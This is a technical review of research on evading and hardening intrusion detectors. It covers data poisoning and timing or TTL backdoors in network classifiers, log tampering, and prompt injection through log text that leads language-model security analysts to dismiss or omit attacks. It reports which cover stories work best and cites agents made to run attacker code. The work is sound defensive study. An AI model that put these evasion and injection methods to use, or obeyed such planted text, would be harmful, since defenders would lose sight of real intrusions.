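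Pausing updates when false alarms increase has a similar drawback, because a company-wide software upgrade also causes false alarms. The model may then stop learning just when it is most out of date. Unicorn's designers accepted this problem and chose not to update the model at all. *METANOIA* (2025) instead presents a provenance-based detector that learns continually, and notes that some earlier systems retrain with human guidance. A person can often tell an upgrade from an intrusion, but nobody has time to check every new event.

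Automatic labels are cheaper but can reinforce the detector's mistakes. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* cites a malware detector that got worse as it retrained on its own unverified labels. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can poison only a fixed number of updates from those who can keep poisoning them. An intruder who stays for a year may well be in the second group, so a defence that recovers from one bad update may not be enough.

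Another approach is to store a sample of old data and mix it into every update, so the model learns new activity without forgetting the old. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tested this on CICIDS2017, a public collection of labelled traffic. After four rounds of training, the model was 99.9% accurate with the stored sample and 0.5% accurate without it.

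The stored sample then becomes a target, because any corrupted record in it affects every later update. With a poisoning budget of 1%, changing labels in the sample cut accuracy to 0.5%, as bad as having no sample. An operator would quickly notice such a drop, but a backdoor triggered by packet timing was much harder to spot. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, while 95–100% of attack traffic with the trigger timing got through.

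Both attacks require changing the stored records, which an outsider normally cannot do but an intruder with administrator rights might. An organisation can restrict write access and check before each update that nobody has altered the records. These precautions take little effort, but they do not help if the records were already corrupt when they entered the sample.

### A backdoor through one device's traffic

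The main backdoor experiments use classifiers trained on labelled examples of both attacks and harmless traffic. Most of the APT detectors described so far learn only from normal activity, so these results may not carry over to them. There is less evidence on poisoned provenance graphs, though *MirGuard* (2025) includes them in its tests.

*PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) gives the attacker the least access. The attacker controls one device and knows which traffic statistics the model uses, but cannot see the model or change any labels. During training, the attacker adds bursts of extra packets to the device's harmless traffic. The victim correctly labels this traffic as harmless, and the model learns to associate the altered statistics with that label. Later, the attacker adds similar bursts to attack traffic, and the model classifies it as harmless.

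Chathoth and Lee tested this on traffic from an industrial pump-control system and from a network of nine internet-connected devices. When 2% of the training data contained the trigger, the detector missed 72% to 98% of the attack traffic containing it in 11 of 12 tests. In the other test, which used traffic from the Mirai botnet, it missed 39%. The abstract puts the amount of poisoned data needed at 1% or less, but these main results all use 2%. Relabelling attacks as harmless, without a trigger, required changing 15% to 80% of the labels, although those figures are for a success rate of 100%.

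This access is realistic for an APT, since an intruder often controls at least one machine whose traffic the defender records. The amount of data is less realistic. One of nine devices can easily supply 2% of the training data, but one ordinary laptop among thousands would rarely do so.

Chathoth and Lee also tried a defence called activation clustering, which looks for differences inside the neural network between harmless traffic and attacks that it has classified as harmless. The defence works if the two form separate clusters, but the marked attacks were spread across both. Limiting how much training data can come from any one device would address the attack more directly, but they did not test this.

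### Backdoors that use false labels

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more powerful attacker. The researchers used about 1.9 million flow records from simulated attacks on a small company. They planted a trigger in 1% of the flows, half malicious and half harmless, and labelled the malicious ones as harmless. The trigger was an unusual value for time-to-live, a number in each packet that limits how many routers the packet can pass through.

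They trained a small neural network on this data, then found the backdoor by calculating how much each input contributed to each decision. Most of the flows classified as harmless formed one group, but there was a second group for which the model relied heavily on the time-to-live value, which was the same for every flow in that group. To remove the backdoor, they deleted the connections that carried this input along the paths typical of the second group. The table shows the model's accuracy on malicious flows.

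| Inputs used by the trigger | No trigger | Trigger, before removal | Trigger, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 91.3% | 5.2% | 90.9% |
| Two | 90.9% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Accuracy on flows without the trigger barely changed. The method needs no retraining, so it takes little computation, but an analyst has to decide whether an odd pattern is a backdoor or a legitimate feature of the network. The method also requires data that contain the trigger. The trigger was easy to recognise because its values never occurred in the clean data, so a simple check for values outside the usual range might have found it too. A trigger made from common values would be a harder test of the method.

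Høyheim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a public site, or bribe or infiltrate a company that labels data. Either could affect a security firm that trains one model for many customers. A company that trains on its own logs and labels them itself is less exposed. Recording where each batch came from and who labelled it would limit the damage from a bad supplier, and a second person can relabel a random sample. In this experiment, about 0.5% of the labels were false, so a sample of 1,000 records would contain around five false labels.

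Spot checks are much less useful if the attacker needs to poison only a few records. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports effective backdoors after poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or ten records in a million. At that rate, a random check of 1,000 records would have about a 1% chance of including a poisoned one.

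The study used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public set of labelled traffic with more than 80 measurements per flow, and a neural network with five hidden layers. The 0.001% figure does not hold for every attack. For password-guessing traffic, corrupting that share of the records gave a success rate of only 28%, and the rate reached 100% at 0.005%, or 50 records in a million. Some triggers that combined two measurements worked better at very low levels of corruption. In one such test, accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%, so an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the corruption.

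Spelter and colleagues assume the attacker has limited control over the training data and no direct access to the model. They mention frequent retraining and data sharing between networks as possible openings. An intruder who can edit the training records could easily change 50 of them, but one who can only send traffic would find this harder because they cannot choose how the victim labels it.

### Finding the trigger and removing it

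Spelter and colleagues look for the trigger by comparing the suspect model with a distilled one, a second model of the same design trained to imitate the first on a small set of trusted data. They alter one measurement at a time and record how easily each model's output changes to "harmless". A large difference between the models suggests that the measurement is part of a trigger.

Comparing the suspect model with the distilled model matters because clean models can also be very sensitive to some measurements. In one test, the poisoned measurement ranked 21st by the suspect model's sensitivity alone, but first after the comparison. In another, it came second, just behind a clean measurement, so an analyst should check several high-ranking measurements. The method also needs some data that are definitely clean, which are hard to obtain if an intruder may have been present for months.

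Once the analyst knows the trigger, data sanitisation can remove the training records that contain it. The defender then has to retrain the model from scratch, which requires the original data. Spelter and colleagues describe this option but report no results for it.

Sanitisation is harder when the trigger is unknown. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which targeted poisoning evaded the sphere defence, a filter that discards training points too far from the centre of their class. The attacker can keep every poisoned point inside the accepted radius, as with the running mean. With 15% of the data poisoned, the attack on a malware detector succeeded 91% of the time.

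Neuron pruning does not require the original training data. The defender finds the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger, disables them, and briefly trains the model on new, clean data to repair any damage. The table shows the success rate of the password-guessing backdoor before and after pruning and retraining.

| Training data poisoned | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
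| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Spelter and colleagues report that the model still performed normally on clean traffic. Searching for the trigger and training the distilled model take extra computation, so the researchers recommend running these checks offline when the organisation retrains its detector. Pruning worked well except at a poisoning rate of 0.005%, where about a quarter of the attacks carrying the trigger still got through. That was also the lowest rate at which the backdoor worked every time, so a careful attacker would be likely to choose it.

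## Attacks on the logs and on the language models that read them

A detector can score its input correctly and still be wrong about what happened on the machine if an intruder has tampered with the logs. Suppose an intruder's process writes a malicious file, and the intruder deletes the record of that event before it reaches the detector. The provenance graph then shows no link between the process and the file, and a low anomaly score is correct for that graph. A better model would not help, because the graph is missing the event. If a language model reads the logs, an intruder can also mislead it by planting text in an otherwise accurate record.

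### Four powers over the evidence

Heinzl and Nissl distinguish four powers an attacker may have over the evidence. They overlap, and an intruder can have several at once.

| Power | Example | What may still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing file times | Giving a malicious file the date of a genuine one | A separate log record of the change |
| Deleting or delaying single records | Altering records that are waiting to be saved | Cryptographic checks on the log |
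| Controlling one host or its logger | Turning off logging during an attack | Records from other machines or the network |
| Controlling every sensor | Removing all traces of an event | Nothing in the records |

The SolarWinds intruder changed file timestamps and turned off logging on individual machines. A mismatch between a file's timestamp and the log can expose the change, but some harmless programs also preserve old timestamps, so a mismatch doesn't prove an attack. An intruder who attacks the service that synchronises the machines' clocks can put records from different machines in the wrong order without editing them.

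Heinzl and Nissl checked what detector designers assume about log tampering. In 28 of 38 papers on provenance-based detectors and related systems, the designers trust the operating system's kernel, the logger or the stored logs, or put tampering out of scope. None of the 38 papers states which conclusions would still hold if an intruder deleted, delayed or forged records. The systems in the other ten papers aren't necessarily safer, because designers who don't mention tampering may be making the same assumption.

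This assumption lets researchers study detection separately from log security, which is reasonable in an experiment. But a detector's reported recall applies only to attacks whose records survive. A few investigation tools make weaker assumptions. One treats the operating system as compromised and observes it from the hypervisor, which works only if the intruder has not also compromised the hypervisor.

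### How tamper-evident logging works

Tamper-evident logging lets an auditor detect changes to records that already exist. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, present Nitro, a logger for Linux. The logger and a trusted auditor start with the same secret. For each record, the logger calculates a tag, a short number that depends on both the record and a secret key, and combines it with a running tag for the whole log:

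running tag after record *i* = running tag after record *i* − 1 ⊕ tag(record *i*, key *i*)

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. After each record, the logger derives a new key and overwrites the old one. Nobody can feasibly work out the old key from the new one, but the auditor can recreate every key from the original secret and check the final tag.

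If an intruder gains full control of the machine after record 100 and wants to change record 50, they can't calculate a valid tag for the altered record because key 50 no longer exists on the machine. Guessing a 128-bit tag would succeed about once in 2¹²⁸ attempts.

Deleting the latest records can be easier. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted, so an intruder could delete records 81 to 100 and present the old tag for record 80 as the final one, and the shortened log would pass the check. Nitro prevents this by encrypting the tags it stores. The stored tags also help the auditor find how much of the log is intact up to the first change, whereas a single final tag shows only that somebody changed the log.

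The guarantee covers only records signed before the intruder took control. After that, the intruder has the current key and can sign false records. The method also can't recover deleted records, so the defender needs copies on another machine or on storage that nobody can overwrite. It doesn't protect unsigned records either. Many loggers queue new records before signing them, and an intruder who gains control quickly can alter them in the queue. Nitro narrows this gap by signing each record immediately.

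Logging systems can also lose records without tampering, when a machine is overloaded. In stress tests, Nitro lost almost no records, while other logging systems lost 31% to 98% of theirs. An intruder might exploit this by keeping a machine busy during an attack, though Zhao and colleagues treat overload as a separate problem from tampering.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Amazon's integrity checks for its cloud logs require customers to trust Amazon as the operator. Heinzl and Nissl report that none of the detectors they audited takes the guarantees of secure logging into account, for example by treating unverified records differently from verified ones.

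### Language models as analysts

Companies use language models to triage alarms and reconstruct intrusions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a study of working security teams in which the models mostly assisted analysts rather than deciding alone. In research systems, the models operate more independently.

*ProvAgent* uses a conventional detector to raise alarms and then four language-model agents to investigate them. The Analyst compares each flagged item with harmless items that have the same name or behave similarly, and confirms it only if normal variation can't explain the difference. The Investigator follows the provenance graph outwards from confirmed items and sends new suspects back to the Analyst. The Leader arranges the findings into attack stages and looks for gaps. For example, if an intruder moved to another machine but the agents haven't found a stolen password,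 the Leader may ask the others to look for evidence of one. The Reporter writes up the result.

On five attacks in DARPA's Cadets and Theia recordings, the conventional detector found 14 of 49 signs of intrusion. The investigation raised this to 33 with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and 40 with GPT-5.2. The cheapest configuration cost about $0.06 per day of logs. But DARPA published descriptions of these attacks years ago, and the models may have seen them in training, so new attacks could be harder to reconstruct.

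Without the harmless examples, the Analyst confirmed so many odd events as attacks that the investigation kept expanding until it ran out of computing resources. ProvAgent investigates each day separately, which can split a long campaign into unrelated pieces.

Its designers assume that nobody can tamper with collected logs. But the Leader dismisses the remaining findings as false alarms if it can't connect them into an attack, so an intruder who deleted the record of one important step might get the others dismissed. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes agents with a more cautious rule. They close an alarm only if they have positive evidence that the activity is harmless or that the alarm itself contains nothing suspicious, not merely because they found no related threats.

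Language models make serious mistakes even when nobody tries to deceive them. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a 200-person company with infrastructure modelled on Google's. Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reviewed the alerts from an earlier detection stage. They cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three, but Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that stage had detected, and Flash-Lite did the same for 17.

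### How a log entry can act as an instruction

Outsiders choose much of the text in a log, including file names, command lines, web addresses and attempted usernames. A language model that reads the log receives this text together with its instructions, with no reliable boundary between the two. An intruder can therefore write text that the model treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. The intruder doesn't need access to the logging system, because the defender's software records the text.

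A cover story gives the model a false but plausible explanation for suspicious activity, such as a claim that an administrator approved it. If the model treats the explanation as true, it may reach the wrong verdict even while following its instructions perfectly.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists further risks for models that investigate as well as judge. The model may adopt the intruder's account in its final report, run searches or tools outside the investigation, or pass invented signs of intrusion to an analyst who has learned to trust the system.

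### Success rates in experiments

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, on synthetic logs. The model's task was to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. For each combination of attack, task and defence, they added misleading text to 120 malicious entries. The table shows how often the two most successful kinds of text led the model to dismiss, omit or play down the attack. The last two defences in the table also mark log text as untrusted.

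| Task | Misleading text | No defence | Marked as untrusted | Suspicious text filtered | Restricted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify | Imitation of trusted formatting | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | Imitation of trusted formatting | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
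| Recommend | Imitation of trusted formatting | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable because a model can leave out an attack without calling it harmless. A monitoring system that looked only for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of these failures. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked in classification and rarely worked elsewhere.

Pandey and Bhujang report that their strongest defence cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%, but these averages include two kinds of attack that almost always failed. Across the six rows in the table, the average falls from about 51% to about 23% with either of the last two defences. Differences between individual figures of less than about 7 to 9 percentage points may be due to chance.

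False claims inside a file can still mislead newer models. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, took malicious Windows programs and, without changing their code, added text claiming that the programs belonged to a security product. Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified 35 of the original files as malicious, but it classified 30 of them as benign after the change. Direct instructions to the model did not change any of its verdicts to benign.

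GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never rated any of the 35 altered files as benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them as less than malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 rated 15 that way. GPT-5.5 Pro had rated some files as only suspicious before the attack, so the attack did not cause all of these lower ratings. The cover story worked less well on Linux malware, whose behaviour did not fit the claimed product.

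In Canale, the attacker was another language model that wrote text for fields an intruder could control, received only the reviewing model's verdict as feedback, and tried again. The table excludes attacks that the reviewing model dismissed even without misleading text.

| Reviewing model | Attacks tested | Dismissed after one attempt | Dismissed by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27 | 22% | 56% after eight |
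| Gemini 4 | 24 | 17% | 17% after four |

Gemini 4 did better, but its 17% is only four of 24 attacks, and it was tested with fewer attempts. The successful texts were cover stories, whereas fixed instructions caused only one wrongful dismissal by Flash-Lite and none by Gemini 4. A test that uses only well-known instruction phrases would therefore make both models look safer than they are.

A deceived agent that can act may do more damage than a model that only gives a wrong verdict. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which planted monitoring data led IT-operations agents to compromise their own systems. Teams of agents may also be easier to exploit than single agents. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) cites tests with GPT-4o in which single agents subjected to prompt injection ran an attacker's code in 2–4% of cases, while a multi-agent system did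 so in 72–80%. ProvAgent also passes findings between agents, but its design differs from that of the tested system, and none of its published research questions covers prompt injection.

Attack success rates also vary widely in more general tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if it triggered a harmful action and concealed it. *INFUSE* (2026) found an average success rate of 19.6%, but rates of 36.5% and 49.1% on two security tasks, so working on security did not reliably make the models harder to attack.

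### Attempts outside the laboratory

Intruders have tampered with logs in real attacks, including SolarWinds, but the evidence for prompt injection against security analysts comes mostly from experiments. Choi and colleagues cite the Skynet malware, which Check Point Research found in circulation in 2025. It contained a direct instruction to language models, but the model detected the instruction and did not follow it. *When Binaries Talk Back* mentions newer malware aimed at AI analysts, so attempts have continued.

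None of these studies documents a real intrusion that escaped detection because planted text misled a model. Such an intrusion would be hard to discover, since its only visible result might be a closed alert. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that these systems are safe.

### Separating data from instructions

Marking log text as untrusted takes little effort and often helps, but many attacks can still succeed. When Choi and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to treat text inside files as unverified claims, the number of malicious files it classified as benign fell from 29 of 35 to 15. Filters also miss attacks. *When Binaries Talk Back* cites a filter that caught all 20 injections in lists of text but only 15 of 24 in reconstructed program code. Attackers who adapted to it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts.

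A stronger method, CaMeL, plans an agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data, so the data can't add new actions to the plan. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that in general agent tasks, CaMeL cut attack success against GPT-4o mini from 45% to 5%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 70% to 32.5%. The drop may be especially large in investigations, because the next search often depends on what the last one found. CaMeL also can't correct false statements in the data, so a cover story could still lead to a wrong verdict.

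### Limiting what the model may do

An organisation can also limit the harm a deceived model causes. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules, not the model, determine the available actions. A successful injection can still trigger a permitted action, so the rules should exclude any action that would help an intruder, such as deleting logs.

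A language model's power to close alerts also needs limits. In Canale's final design, the most suspicious alerts go straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 can close the others only if it reports at least 90% confidence that they are harmless. The detection stage found 127 attacks across three simulations, and 102 of them went straight to analysts. Gemini 4 closed none of the other 25, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

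In three new simulations, however, it removed four of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict. An adaptive attacker failed to get any of seven attacks removed, although Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases. Those two attacks had each raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven cases are too few to show that the failure rate is low, and the simulation normally logs every part of the system, which a real intruder might prevent.

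### Checking claims against the original records

Software can check many cover stories without relying on a language model. If a file supposedly comes from a security vendor, the software can verify its digital signature. If a command is supposedly part of an approved repair, it can look for the approval in the company's own system. Choi and colleagues propose labelling each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted before the model reads it. They tested telling the model to distrust claims, but they didn't test this stronger check.

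Asking a model to cite the records behind its verdict is useful but not sufficient. In Canale's tests, the models never cited an event that was missing from their evidence, yet they still dismissed attacks. A checker therefore has to confirm both that the cited records exist and that they support the conclusion. Heinzl and Nissl suggest presenting each conclusion with its source records, the rules that connect them and the assumptions it depends on. None of the systems they surveyed provides all of this.

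Such checks fail if the intruder can also alter the records they rely on. An intruder with an administrator's account might issue a command and forge the approval it cites. The checks are more reliable if they use evidence outside the intruder's control, such as a log from another machine or a record that the host signed before the intruder took over.

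## Making detectors harder to evade, and testing the result

Secure logging can't stop mimicry, because every record of a mimicry attack is accurate. Designers have to change the detector itself, and have tried tracing events back to their causes, training on altered graphs, checking each program against its own usual behaviour, combining several kinds of evidence, and removing the component that an attack exploits. Most tests of these defences reuse attacks built for older detectors, so the results are less reassuring than they look.

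### Linking events to their root cause

A few intermediate processes can hide a break-in from a detector like Unicorn, whose labels usually reach back only three steps. R-CAID, which Goyal, Wang and Bates presented in 2024, addresses this by linking each node directly to its root causes, the items where its history begins, before encoding it. A process twenty steps from a malicious download is then only one step from it in the model's input graph. An intruder can still visit ordinary websites as cover, but those visits now share a root cause with the attack, so they look less like a genuine user's browsing.

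The link is useful only if the root cause looks suspicious. Every request to a public web server starts at an outside address, so an attack on nginx and a harmless page view may have similar root causes. In the SolarWinds case, the root cause on a customer's machine was a signed update. The log must also still contain the root cause, and after a year it probably won't if the company deletes logs after 90 days.

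A detector must also work when nobody is trying to evade it. Moon and colleagues trained five copies of a reimplemented R-CAID and measured a mean ADP of 0.10 on Cadets and about zero on ClearScope and Theia. These results are weak evidence about the original R-CAID, because a reimplementation can introduce errors and this one did not score some malicious nodes.

### Training on altered graphs

Extra connections can change a process's vector until the process looks harmless. *MirGuard* describes a detector that learns to ignore such changes. During training, the detector makes altered copies of each graph by adding or deleting nodes and edges and by swapping the features of nodes of the same type. To keep the copies plausible, rules allow a process to read a file, contact a network address or start another process, but don't allow a file to connect directly to a network address.

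The model then learns to give two altered versions of one graph similar encodings, and unrelated graphs different ones. If *a* and *a*′ are the encodings of the two versions, the contrastive loss is

loss = −ln( *e*^(sim(*a*, *a*′)/*T*) / Σₖ *e*^(sim(*a*, *k*)/*T*) )

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and the sum covers *a*′ and the encodings of the unrelated graphs. The constant *T* sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose *T* is 0.5 and two unrelated graphs have similarities of 0.1 and 0.2 to *a*. If *a*′ has a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.37. If the alterations reduce that similarity to 0.3, the loss rises to 0.91, and training adjusts the model to bring the two versions closer together.

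After training, MirGuard groups the normal encodings into clusters. Its anomaly score is the distance from a new encoding to the nearest cluster centre, divided by the average such distance in training.

An attack may itself be a small change to a normal graph. When an intruder takes over nginx and alters index.html, the graph gains a "write" edge from a process to a file, which MirGuard's rules allow. A model that has learned to ignore such added edges may also ignore the attack. MirGuard is meant to ignore harmless changes and react to malicious ones, but its rules check only whether an edge is possible, and a malicious write is possible too.

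The paper tests the detector against five kinds of manipulation, at rates of 10% to 50% of the graph's nodes or edges. It doesn't name the dataset, but the scores without an attack match its results for Cadets. The table gives the AUC at the 50% rate. The last two rows show poisoning attacks, which alter the training data.

| Manipulation | ThreaTrace | Magic | Flash | MirGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
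| None | 0.954 | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Edges added | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.828 | 0.972 |
| Features changed | 0.871 | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.988 |
| Edges and features changed | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.865 | 0.975 |
| Training nodes and edges changed | 0.761 | 0.815 | 0.753 | 0.962 |
| Training features changed | 0.874 | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.981 |

MirGuard lost far less than its rivals, but several of the rivals' reported figures can't be right. For example, the paper gives Magic a precision of 0.334 and an F1 of 0.533, but F1 can't exceed 0.50 at that precision. The test also uses ThreaTrace's long list of malicious nodes, which makes high scores easier to reach.

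Even at the lowest rate, the five attacks made tens of thousands of changes, but no attack searched for the changes that would lower MirGuard's score most. The attacks also resembled the alterations MirGuard was trained on. In the ProvNinja experiments, random changes gave the attacker no advantage, while carefully chosen ones cut recall by more than half, so resistance to random changes is little evidence of resistance to chosen ones.

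Adversarial training replaces random alterations with the worst ones the designer can find. In its standard form, training chooses the model's parameters *θ* to minimise

average over *x* of ( max over allowed *δ* of error(*θ*, *x* + *δ*) )

At each step, the designer attacks the current model to find the change *δ* that causes the largest error, then trains the model to handle the altered example correctly. This works quite well for images, where researchers have millions of labelled examples and can compute an attack quickly.

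Adversarial training is less well suited to APT detectors. To teach a model not to miss disguised attacks, the designer needs examples of attacks to disguise, but most provenance-based detectors train only on normal activity. *MirGuard* cites the scarcity of malicious examples as a reason to avoid the method. If each attack also takes tens of thousands of added events, running one at every training step is very slow. The model also learns to resist only the kinds of changes the designer included in training, so training against added edges may not help against an intruder who replaces rare actions with common ones.

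### Checking a program against its identity

ThreaTrace and Flash check whether a process behaves like processes in general. This is a weak test, since a mail program is still a process after an intruder takes it over. *ProvAgent* gives the example of nginx, which mostly uses the network, and cat, a Linux tool that mostly reads files. Both are processes, but it would be odd for nginx to behave like cat.

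ProvAgent's detector therefore defines identity more narrowly, by a process's name, a file's path or a connection's port. It describes each node by its text, how often it performs each kind of action, and the gaps between its events, then adds information from neighbouring nodes. A contrastive loss like MirGuard's pulls together nodes with the same identity and separates them from the rest. The detector raises an alarm when a node behaves more like another identity than its own. It can also report which identity the node resembles, which gives the analyst a starting point.

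This makes arbitrary cover activity risky, because a hijacked mail program that reads files at random looks less like a mail program. But an intruder who knows the design can repeat the program's normal actions instead. Suppose the program usually sends data 90 times for every 10 files it reads, and the intruder also uses it to start 50 other programs. After 90 sends and 10 reads, the cosine similarity between its usual mix of actions and the new one is 0.88. After 900 sends and 100 reads, it is 0.998. The action counts then no longer reveal the attack, though the text and neighbouring nodes still may.

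An intruder can also choose a program whose normal work resembles the attack. For example, backup software reads many files and sends them to another machine, as exfiltration does.

### Voting across several views

A change that hides an attack from one model may expose it to another. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* builds on this idea with ProvFusion, which gives every node three anomaly scores:

- The attribute score measures how far the node's name or path is from those in normal data.
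- The structure score uses only the types of nodes and events around it.
- The causal score measures how surprising the node's most unusual interaction is.

ProvFusion converts each of a node's three scores, for attributes, structure and causality, to its rank among scores from harmless validation data, so 0.98 means higher than 98% of them. Seven detectors then vote. Three use one score each, two combine the node's two highest scores, and two combine all three. Each detector's threshold is the highest value it gave to harmless validation data, and at least four votes are needed to raise an alarm. In one DARPA attack, a compromised Firefox process scored 1.0 for attributes, 0.3 for structure and 1.0 for causality, and received five votes.

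ProvFusion's seven votes are not independent, because they are based on only three scores. On Cadets 2018, it caught 24 of 68 malicious nodes with one false alarm. Removing the attribute or structure view changed neither figure, but without the causal view it caught none. An intruder who fooled the causal view would therefore evade the whole system on that recording. Other views matter more on other recordings. On ClearScope 2019, removing the attribute view cut the number of malicious nodes caught from ten to one.

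Voting among copies of one model gives even less variety. Moon and colleagues tested this on two held-out recordings and found no case where the vote improved precision while catching at least as many attacks as the average copy.

ProvFusion's designers tested it with the attack code that Goyal and colleagues released, adding 1,000 to 5,000 edges. They don't say which recording they used, but the results are consistent with Cadets 2018, the recording in the first row of the table.

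| Added edges | Malicious nodes caught | False alarms | Precision | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1 | 96% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 | 43% | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 | 39% | 1.00 |

The paper's text reports that ProvFusion still caught every malicious item, but its figures show that it caught two fewer. False alarms increased more, from one to 34. ADP does not reflect this because it stays high as long as one node from each attack ranks near the top.

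The design explains why the attack hid so little. ProvFusion merges repeated events between the same two nodes into one edge, so reading the same file 10,000 times counts only once for each type of event. The causal score is also a maximum, not an average. If one event scores 4.6 and the intruder adds 99 events that score 0.1, the average falls to about 0.15 but the maximum is still 4.6. The added events can help the intruder only by changing how the model scores the original event, which the attack of Goyal and colleagues wasn't designed to do.

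### Removing the graph encoder

Covering connections work against Euler and Argus because a graph encoder lets one connection affect the score of another. Zhao and Hassan built their simple flow model, GIDS-Lite, without one. It describes each connection with 296 numbers covering the two machines, how their descriptions compare, and how often and how recently they have been in contact. It compresses these numbers to 12 using PCA, reconstructs the original 296, and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

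The covering attack doesn't apply directly to this model, but added connections still change some of its inputs, such as the number of machines each machine contacts. The model's geometry shows how much the inputs must change to hide an attack.

The 12 components define a flat surface inside the 296-dimensional space, and the error is a connection's distance *d* from it. Moving along the surface changes nothing, so the cheapest evasion is to move straight towards it until the distance is just below the threshold *t*:

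smallest change = *d* − *t*

Zhao and Hassan found that the typical change needed to evade detection was 12.4 standard deviations on Campus, 3.3 on LANL, 1.9 on OpTC and 1.8 on CI-2017. The model ranked attacks best on OpTC and CI-2017, where evasion took the smallest changes, so good detection did not make the model robust to evasion.

The formula also shows that raising *t* to reduce false alarms makes evasion easier, because it brings every detected attack closer to the threshold. The OpTC result comes from a threshold that flagged 59% of harmless events. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model caught no attacks on OpTC, so evasion could not be tested at that rate.

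### What a certificate promises

Certified robustness replaces tests with a proof that, for a given input, no change within a stated limit can alter the detector's decision, whatever method the attacker uses. This proof, called a certificate, does not cover larger changes or changes of another kind.

One way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed for images. A version for graphs could draw many random samples of the graph, keep each edge with probability *q*, and raise an alarm if more than half the samples look malicious. Suppose a share *p* of samples look malicious before the intruder adds *k* edges. A sample contains none of the new edges with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, and such a sample looks just like one from the original graph. With enough samples, the alarm is therefore guaranteed if

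*p*(1 − *q*)^*k* > 1/2

If *p* is 0.95 and each sample keeps 10% of the edges, the guarantee covers six added edges. Keeping only 1% extends it to 63.

A limit of this size is far too small for provenance graphs. It took about 40,000 added edges to hide the attack in the StreamSpot recordings from Unicorn. Raising the limit to that number would mean keeping only about 16 in every million edges in each sample. The attack graph has about 28,000 edges, so the average sample would contain less than half an edge of it, too little for any detector to recognise the attack. More refined proofs give better limits, but discarding more of the intruder's additions still means keeping less of the attack to detect.

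An intruder can add a great many events unnoticed, so a more suitable guarantee would be that no number of added events can lower the score. Velox has this property if its bug is fixed. Each event's score then depends only on its own type and the names of its two nodes, and a node's score is the highest among its events, so extra events can't lower it. The released version lacks this guarantee because the number of events ending at a node changes the numbers that describe that node. An intruder could still evade the corrected version by replacing an unusual event with a common one, or by adding so many odd events that the real alarm goes unnoticed.

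### Why surviving an old attack is weak evidence

The table compares the published robustness tests.

| Defence | Data | Attack | Built for this defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirGuard | Cadets | 10–50% of nodes or edges changed | No | AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.962 at worst |
| ProvAgent | Cadets | Released code of Goyal and colleagues | No | Detection reported as stable |
| ProvFusion | Cadets | 1,000–5,000 edges added | No | Correct alarms fell from 24 to 22, false alarms rose from 1 to 34 |
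| GIDS-Lite | Campus, CI-2017, OpTC | Inputs moved by two standard deviations | Yes | Recall fell by 1, 78 and 60 points |

Only one defence in the table was tested against an attack designed to defeat it, and it did badly on two of three datasets. That attacker had unusual freedom because it could alter the model's inputs directly. One case doesn't prove that the other defences would fail too, but research on image classifiers suggests they might. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten methods for detecting manipulated images, mostly with attacks designed for each method.

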